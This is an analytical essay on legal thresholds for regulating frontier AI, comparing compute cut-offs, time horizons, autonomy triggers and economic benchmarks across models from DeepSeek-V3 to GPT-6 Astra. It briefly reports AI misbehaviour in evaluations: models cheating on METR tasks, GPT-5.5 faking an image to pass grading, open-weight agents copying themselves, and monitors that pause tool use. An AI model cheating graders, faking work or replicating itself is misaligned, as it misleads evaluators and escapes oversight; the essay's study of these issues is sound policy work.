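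Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The 29-hour browser attack described earlier worked only against a copy that lacked some of the released product's protections. When the experts discovered this, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which it did by hour 41.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the first model to reach the Critical level, and OpenAI released the model two days later. By then, staff had encrypted saved versions of Astra, and it had to pass tests of its behaviour before employees could use it widely. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

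OpenAI at first let only a small group of outside testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to add vetted defenders later. Accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a version that refuses more requests. An automatic monitor checks the model's use of tools and can pause or end a task. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work not directly related to security.

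These measures delayed Astra, but they fell short of the halt in the 2025 framework. OpenAI continued smaller training runs while it built the safeguards, and restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before the formal determination. By the time it declared the threshold crossed, it considered the safeguards sufficient for release. The framework had also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical, but the update was still unfinished on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the practical consequences followed from the earlier "cannot rule out" finding, which is a good reason to attach duties to it. If duties began only with the formal determination, a company could postpone them by delaying that determination.

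### What the wording leaves to judgement

The framework does not define how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. In broader testing by Irregular, an outside evaluator, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

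"Hardened" is the most contestable word. In Irregular's tests, Astra had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI's framework treats hardening as a matter of degree, since its lower "High" level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, but it does not specify how much hardening the Critical level requires.

It is also unclear what counts as human intervention. People chose Astra's targets, supplied the source code and tools, and told it to adapt the browser attack. That last request didn't suggest how to proceed, so OpenAI could reasonably disregard it, but a strict reader would call it an intervention. In its public summary, OpenAI says that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", a looser standard that a model could meet even if a person guided some of the steps.

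A legislator could replace the disputed words with a fixed test. For example, a model might have to break into two named products, in their official versions, within 72 hours and with no human message after the first. On OpenAI's results, Astra would have passed on the operating system but failed on the browser because a human sent it a second message. The rule would have missed a model that had broken into both. The test would also become unreliable once the products' makers fixed the flaws that earlier models had found.

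Vague wording avoids that mistake, but its effect depends on who applies it. The framework allows for "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The leadership resolved the doubts about Astra in favor of caution. Under the same text, a company that wanted to avoid the duties could have cited Irregular's results and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Gaming an autonomy threshold

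The easiest way around a rule about acting "without human intervention" is to add a human who approves everything. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money once a user clicks to approve, which they say carries about the same risk as one that needs no click. They also warn that users who lose interest may approve actions without reading them. A tester can check whether the approver matters by replacing the person with a program that approves every request. If the agent still succeeds, the human added nothing to its ability, and the agent should count as autonomous under the rule.

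As with time horizons, a developer could test its model with a weaker scaffold than customers will use. AISI improved one model's instructions and tools and raised its success rate on cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. OpenAI's framework calls for the best scaffolds available and treats any result as a lower bound. Even an honest test can go out of date because users may build a better scaffold after release.

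Autonomy is harder to detect when several agents split the work. In the replication tests with open-weight models, one agent broke into the target and handed the copying to another. A tester who examined each agent alone would have found one that could break in and one that could copy files, but none that could do the whole job. Zheng and colleagues note that the autonomy of such a system may not belong to any single component. The scale by Feng and colleagues has a related weakness as a legal test, because it allows the "user" to be another AI. Two agents that approve each other's actions would both rank at level 4, although no person is involved. A threshold would have to apply to the whole system and count only help from humans.

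## Share of economic work as the yardstick

The best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Besides requiring autonomy, this definition sets a threshold for economic share, the fraction of paid work that AI can do, or does, to a professional standard.

Researchers use tests to estimate how much work AI could do. Usage data roughly indicate how much work people and firms actually give it. Neither is enough to determine AI's effect on output, wages or jobs, which also depends on prices and on what displaced workers do next. A law that refers to "the share of work done by AI" could mean any of these three.

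### One economy, four answers

Suppose an economy has 100 types of task and pays $100 billion a year in wages. AI can do 60 of them to a professional standard, but most of these are quick and cheap, and together they account for only $30 billion of the wages. Firms have so far delegated $10 billion worth of work to AI. The workers who did it find other work for half their time, at the same rate, so total wages fall by $5 billion.

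| What the law measures | Value | Does a 50% trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Task types AI can do | 60% | Yes |
| Wages paid for the tasks AI can do | 30% | No |
| Wages paid for the work firms have delegated | 10% | No |
| Fall in total wages | 5% | No |

The first two values differ because of the weights. Each of the 60 types accounts for 0.5% of wages on average, and each of the other 40 for 1.75%. AI would have to master about 12 more types, 72 in all, before the tasks it can do made up half of the wage bill. The delegated share could stay at 10% even if AI mastered all 100 types, because that share depends on what firms decide to delegate.

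### The charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI under the charter's definition before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The charter does not say what "most" means in that definition or name anyone to estimate the chance, so OpenAI would judge for itself whether the commitment applied.

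The definition of AGI mattered more in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which invested in the company in 2019 and gained the right to sell products based on its "pre-AGI" technologies. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a more concrete test than the charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 on.

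In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This changed the test from a share of work to a sum of money, and the two can diverge widely. A company could earn $100 billion from a modest product with a billion customers. If several companies had systems that could do most human work, competition might keep all of their profits low.

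The contract also had to settle who would decide whether AGI had been achieved. Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had a motive, since a declaration could end or change Microsoft's rights. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) then announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

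The same agreement contained a compute threshold. Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, limits on training compute would apply. The companies thus used compute to limit Microsoft's model development, and expert judgement to apply the economic definition.

The AGI clause lasted only six more months. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. Calendar dates replaced the economic threshold, and both companies cited predictability as a benefit. They had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers,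 so the change is only weak evidence that the definition was unworkable. OpenAI's new principles, published the same month, also put less weight on AGI than its charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Testing AI on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own test of economic ability. It covers the mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages in every sector that contributes more than 5% of US GDP. These nine sectors yield 44 occupations, whose workers earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. To score a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its output with a human professional's without knowing which is which.

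In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. Counting ties can push a model over a threshold. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties, so a trigger set at 60% would flag it only if ties counted.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid for, most of them collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans and data analysis, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

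| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July score comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two developers. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives a slightly higher July figure of 16.1%. The November score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

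Part of the rise reflects better testing. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By the July update, they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each draft until it found one acceptable or the budget ran out. That budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

The choice of grader matters as much. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its verdicts matched those of human judges. It scored newer models much higher than human judges did, at 17.9% rather than 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% rather than 8.3% for Opus 4.8. Both models would have passed a 15% trigger under the automated judge's scores, but neither would have under the human scores. One reason is that an AI judge is bad at the same things as the AI workers.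 For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting it.

### Three tests, one month

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these two tests with APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks from the company Mercor. The last row of the table gives the best score on each in February 2026.

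| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 mainly digital occupations | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grader | Human experts | AI, with a list of required facts | Human evaluators |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

A 50% trigger would therefore have applied under GDPval but not under the other two. The choice of test still mattered late in the year, when Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, more than three times its score on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects take people longer, so longer tasks do not explain the gap. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing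 music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A time horizon therefore cannot summarise how well models do this kind of work.

Each of these tests leaves much of the economy unmeasured. All three exclude physical work. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data or conversations with colleagues. The Remote Labor Index omits work with clients, such as tutoring, and teamwork, such as project management. If remote work made up a third of all wages and the index represented it perfectly, Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% would correspond to about 14% of all wages.

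The tests also supply context that workers usually have to find for themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham expect that a model with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than it replaced them, with people spending less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking.

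No model has met the standard for employees in Epoch AI's tests on its own work, but the tests also give partial credit. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average across 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. A rule that gave credit for partly finished work would put both models above 50%, while a rule based on whether they could replace an employee would not flag either.

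### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra's release in September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Astra completed 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If that index is used to measure "economically valuable work", Astra falls far short of "most", as does every other model with a published score. GDPval supports the opposite conclusion, because a weaker OpenAI model had already matched or beaten professionals on 74% of its tasks seven months earlier. Under the reported profit test, the answer would have depended on a forecast of OpenAI's earnings rather than on any benchmark.

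Brockman's remark had no contractual effect. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have had to choose between these readings, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on its choice. By September 2026 those payments no longer depended on AGI.

### From ability to use and effects

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how far ability translates into savings. GPT-5 produced its GDPval answers about 90 times faster than a professional, but someone has to check them. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average and checking an answer took 109. GPT-5's answer was better than the professional's 39% of the time. If the professional redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is:

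4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Work then goes only 1.12 times faster than without AI. For GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, checking and redoing the work took longer than doing it without AI. The estimate somewhat understates the benefit of AI, since a professional could accept a tie or correct a poor draft. But it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which occurred in about 3% of the cases GPT-5 lost.

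Usage data avoid the need to guess whether firms will find AI worthwhile. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by occupational task. This shows which work people bring to Claude, but a threshold would have to be based on the share of all work that AI does. If 30% of the conversations were about programming, AI could be doing 5% or 50% of the world's programming. The index also covers only one company's customers.

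Other usage figures measure how many people use AI instead of how much work it does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that close to 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market introduction. A law triggered at 50% adoption would already apply, although some of these users may ask only an occasional question. OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it a "capability overhang", and reports that its typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as its typical user.

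Even heavy use of AI need not reduce paid human work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and growth in AI-related projects could coexist with losses elsewhere. Still, most projects in the Remote Labor Index also come from Upwork, and an automation rate of 41% on that index does not mean that freelancers have lost 41% of their work.

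### Policies with economic triggers

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses profit as its trigger. An AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. For example, a company might promise to donate 20% of annual profits above 1% of world output. If world output is $110 trillion, the threshold is $1.1 trillion, so a company with profits of $1.6 trillion would donate 20% of the extra $500 billion, or $100 billion.

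Such a promise costs a company almost nothing while profits on that scale are remote, so it is easier to obtain early. But nobody receives any money until a company's profits in a single year exceed the threshold, which in this example is 11 times the $100 billion in the Microsoft contract. The promise would be hardest to enforce when payment was due, because the company would then be richer than many of the governments trying to enforce it.

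Profit is also an imperfect measure of what AI does to the economy. When AI companies compete, much of the benefit goes to customers through low prices. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that by early 2026 US consumers were gaining $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, none of which counts as profit. A firm could replace its staff with cheap AI, leaving many people without work, while the AI's developer earned too little to trigger a windfall clause.

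Triggers tied to displacement, such as the unemployment rates in Senator Wyden's bill and Anthropic's economic framework, measure workers' losses instead. They have the opposite weakness, because they show who needs money but not who should pay. A country could lose many jobs to AI from a developer that pays its taxes elsewhere. A government could use displacement to decide when to pay workers and a tax on AI profits to help fund the payments. The tax would have to start at profits well below those that trigger a windfall clause, or the money would arrive too late.

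### A poor alarm for catastrophic risk

A safety rule that applied only to models completing at least 50% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index would not have covered Astra or Fable 5.2. Astra completed about a fifth of the projects, yet it reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, and Anthropic restricts it, warning that people could misuse its abilities for wide-reaching cyberattacks or bioweapons.

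The main problem is that dangerous skills make up a tiny part of the economy. In the earlier example, suppose finding security flaws in software is one of the 100 task types and accounts for 0.2% of wages. An AI that became the best in the world at it would raise the wage-weighted share by only 0.2 percentage points. Testing earlier would not help, because the index gives almost no weight to this dangerous skill.

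Measures of use and effects are also delayed, and Patwardhan and colleagues call them lagging indicators. An unreleased model has no customers, so its measured economic share is close to zero however dangerous it is. Restricting access to a dangerous model would also keep its economic share low, making it less likely to trigger further duties.

Forecasts of the two stages can be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which they say also requires deployment. Progress since 2023 makes both dates look far too late, but the 69-year gap gives some idea of how long a trigger based on deployment might lag behind one based on ability.

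Delay does less damage when the purpose is redistribution than when it is preventing a disaster that cannot be undone, such as a pandemic. A government that recognises lost income six months late can make back payments, though some families will have suffered in the meantime. Observed losses also show who needs help and how much, which a capability test cannot do.

### Gaming an economic threshold

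A developer can influence an economic measure by arguing over which tasks belong in it, because the rules for inclusion are flexible. GDPval counts an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, after weighting, are digital, and it used an OpenAI model to make the classification. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, partly because it excludes work that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser. A company that wanted a high score for its advertising could promote a test of reports and spreadsheets, but if a high score triggered a tax, it might insist on adding music, animation and 3D design.

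How to weight the projects is just as open to dispute. When Mazeika and colleagues published their index, Manus had completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had each completed 2.1%, but Sonnet's projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. The average project cost $633 and the median $200, so a few expensive projects have a large effect on any measure in dollars.

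Falling prices can shrink AI's share of spending even as AI does more work. In the earlier example, AI took over work that used to cost $10 billion in wages. If it does that work for $1 billion, firms spend $95 billion on people and $1 billion on AI, so AI's share of spending is about 1% although it does a tenth of the original work. Cheaper AI would lower the figure further. A law could avoid this by valuing each task at what people charged for it before AI took over, but those prices become less meaningful as the economy changes. A profit trigger has a similar weakness, because a developer can stay below it by cutting prices, spending more on research or moving profits to another company in the same group.

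Counts of job losses caused by AI depend on what employers choose to report. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* uses figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The total includes only companies that named AI as the cause in regulatory filings. If naming AI led to a tax, employers could blame weak demand instead, or let staff leave without replacing them. Without such a tax, a struggling company may prefer to blame AI because investors like to hear that it is modernising. A trigger based on total unemployment or wages is harder to manipulate because it does not depend on employers' explanations for job cuts.

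## Which models each yardstick would flag

The yardsticks give different results for most of the ten models compared here. Eight are general-purpose models released between December 2024 and November 2026. The other two, the 30-billion-parameter student from the earlier distillation example and a typical specialist biology model, represent kinds of system that a general rule could miss.

### The cut-offs

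Laws already use the compute cut-offs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for either, and notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration chose it in 2023. For the capability index, the cut-off is the score of the best model a year before release, as in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The time-horizon cut-offs are 8 hours (a working day) and 40 hours (a working week), both at 50% reliability. On the Remote Labor Index they are 25% and 50%, the latter because half is the lowest figure that could count as "most" in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

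The autonomy yardstick would flag a model if its developer or an outside evaluator has stated that the model can attack well-protected systems without a person steering it.

### The values

The table shows what is known about each model. "Unmeasured" marks a model that is missing from the published results.

| Model and release | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% time horizon | Remote Labor Index | Finding of unaided attack |
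|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3 × 10^24, estimated from disclosed size and data | 18 minutes, older suite | Unmeasured | No |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 1–6 × 10^26, estimated | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26, estimated | 1.8 hours, older suite | 2.1% | No |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1–6 × 10^25, rough estimate | 3.6 hours | 1.7% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Undisclosed | 12.0 hours | 4.2% | Weak targets only |
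| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Undisclosed | At least 16 hours | Unmeasured | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Undisclosed | Beyond the current suite's range, estimated | 20.8% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Undisclosed | Beyond the current suite's range, estimated | 41.3% | Unclear |
| Small distilled model | 10^24, worked example | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Specialist biology model | About 10^24, typical | Cannot take the test | Cannot take the test | No |

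The time horizons come from METR, except for the estimates for the last two general models. The Remote Labor Index scores for Grok 4 and Opus 4.6 come from the Center for AI Safety, the GPT-5 score comes from United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, and the Astra and Fable 5.2 scores come from Anthropic.

The estimate for Grok 4 is fairly secure. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. If the chips ran at 30–50% of their peak speed, training used between 2.7 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is somewhat below Epoch AI's own total but well above 10^26.

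Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, the training compute was between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26. At 30%, the lower figure drops to 9.3 × 10^25, just below the American threshold. A comment on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as much compute as a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained with about 3 × 10^24, which implies 3–6 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 was therefore probably above the threshold.

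Opus 4.6 can't be checked this way. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI allows for speculative entries to be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, so the true figure for Opus 4 could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes both legal thresholds.

Spending suggests that the newest models are large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 1% of that, at Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million. But the total also includes serving customers and running experiments, so it doesn't show how much compute was used to train Fable 5.2.

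### Where the verdicts differ

In the next table, "likely" and "unlikely" mean that indirect evidence points that way.

| Model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Best index score a year earlier | 8 hours | 40 hours | 25% of projects | 50% of projects | Unaided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | No | Likely | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
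| Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | Likely | No | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-5 | Likely | Unlikely | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Likely | Unknown | Likely | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Likely | Unknown | Likely | Yes | Unknown | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Likely | Unknown | Yes | Likely | Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Likely | Unknown | Likely | Likely | Unknown | Yes | No | Unclear |
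| Small distilled model | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Specialist biology model | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The relative index cut-off probably flags all eight general-purpose models. GPT-5 scored 150, against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024. Astra scored 166 when the cut-off was about 150. Opus 4.6 had to beat OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI puts at 143. It almost certainly did, since METR measured its time horizon at 12 hours, compared with 38 minutes for o1. DeepSeek-V3 only had to beat models of GPT-4's generation, and its time horizon was about three times that of the original GPT-4.

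This agreement partly reflects the choice of models, since nearly all of them made news for being close to the frontier. Which models the rule covers also depends on when a regulator applies it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 154, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. From 18 November 2026, a new model therefore needs about 154 points to be in scope, and one only as good as GPT-5 would not be covered.

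Only compute and the relative index flag GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 had the largest known training run of any model, but its time horizon on METR's older task suite was 1.8 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for GPT-5. It also completed only 2.1% of the freelance projects. A follow-up test of general ability would therefore have given a regulator little reason to keep Grok 4 under heavy duties. These results don't prove that Grok 4 was harmless, because neither test measures whether a model can help with weapons.

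DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it, fall below both compute thresholds. METR put the May 2025 version of R1's horizon at 32 minutes, about a third of o3's at the time. The compute thresholds therefore missed a model close to the frontier, but the 8-hour cut-off would have missed it too.

Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that copied itself in the replication tests, is a more worrying case. A model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, four times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Unless its developer trained it on that many tokens or generated a great deal of private synthetic data, it falls below the threshold.

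**Specialised models that every yardstick misses.** Heim and Koessler put a typical biology model's compute at about a hundredth of a general-purpose model's, or about 10^24 FLOP when general-purpose models use 10^26. Such a model may produce only protein or DNA sequences, in which case it cannot attempt METR's software tasks or a freelancer's project. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low index scores despite being very capable in their own field.

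In OpenAI's DNA test, Astra beat a free design program only 11% of the time, despite having the highest index score of any model that month. None of the eight cut-offs would flag the free program. General models are improving at this work, however. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable's less restricted counterpart, scored 85.1% on a 24-hour protein-design test. A general yardstick could eventually flag a general model with the same ability, but it would still not flag the specialist tools.

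### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely took less compute to train. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue this pattern.

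This is because developers changed how they train models. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for the training that followed. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, made tripling the compute for that later training at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train afterwards. With the new methods, a model could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, about 11% of the original cost.

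Applying that ratio to the range for GPT-4.5 gives 1.3 × 10^25 to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI drew the tenfold saving from limited data, the saving varies by benchmark, and GPT-5 had to beat GPT-4.5 rather than match it. Still, the range lies above the European threshold and below the American one. A rule at 10^26 FLOP would probably have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted its more capable successor six months later.

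OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same later training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked enough suitable training data, as well as the time and compute for the necessary experiments, which are slower on a large model. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and considered this a disaster. Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI was trying to avoid a legal threshold.

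Other leading models fit the same pattern. Epoch AI finds that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its compute. Meanwhile, the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was above that level but didn't clearly outperform rival models on benchmarks.

The order of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could reverse depending on which compute a regulator counts. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. It thinks total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The European Commission excludes experiments that only taught the developer's staff something. It counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data,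 so GPT-5's official figure would rise if a larger model wrote some of its training text. It would not count the compute used to train that larger model. If it did, and the larger model were GPT-4.5, GPT-5's total would include GPT-4.5's and therefore exceed it.

The reversal may also have been temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers are increasing the compute for later training tenfold every four months. At that pace, later training soon takes up a large part of the whole budget, and further gains again require more total compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, but the training section of its system card gives no compute figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast was right.

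### When each yardstick would first have fired

| Cut-off | First model over it | Date | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 23 |
| 8-hour horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 35 |
| Unaided attack on protected systems | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 37 |
| 40-hour horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol, disputed | 26 June 2026 | 39 |
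| 25% of freelance projects | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 44 |
| 50% of freelance projects | None so far | | |

The first and last dates are more than three and a half years apart. Dozens of models had exceeded the European compute threshold before anyone reported a model with an 8-hour time horizon. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above that threshold and two above 10^26 FLOP.

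The date on which the relative index would first flag a model is not useful. A rule of this kind applies to the first model that beats the previous year's best, so a model would trigger it almost as soon as it took effect. Regulators could not have used some of the other measures until 2025, because METR introduced time horizons in March of that year and the Remote Labor Index dates from October.

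The dates also depend on who measures. By release date, Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. On the assumptions above, that run would have passed 10^26 FLOP 29 to 72 days after it started, in the summer of 2024. OpenAI knew its own total, so a duty to notify a regulator during training could have applied at least six months before Grok 3 came out.

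A time horizon cannot give such early notice. METR published its figure for Opus 4.6 the same month the model was released, and its figure for Mythos Preview a month after Anthropic announced that model.

Mythos Preview set off the autonomy trigger because of what its developer, Anthropic, reported in *System Card* (2026). According to *Mythos (Claude) Model Card*, a set of notes on that document, Anthropic found that the model could on its own discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. A trigger based on freelance work would have gone off seven months later, when a different model passed 25%.

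The 40-hour date is doubtful because GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends on how METR (2026) scores the runs in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Tabbit (2026), a site that catalogues AI test results, gives 71 hours under a third treatment, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. All three central estimates exceed 8 hours, so the scoring affects only whether the model crosses the 40-hour threshold.

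### Moving each cut-off one step

A small change in the cut-off alters some verdicts and leaves others untouched.

| Cut-off | One step looser | One step stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^24: adds DeepSeek-V3 and possibly the distilled and biology models | 10^26: probably drops GPT-5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^25: probably adds GPT-5 | 10^27: drops Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 |
| Best index score a year earlier | Two years: no change | Six months: makes DeepSeek-V3 borderline |
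| 8 hours | 4 hours: no change | 16 hours: drops Opus 4.6 |
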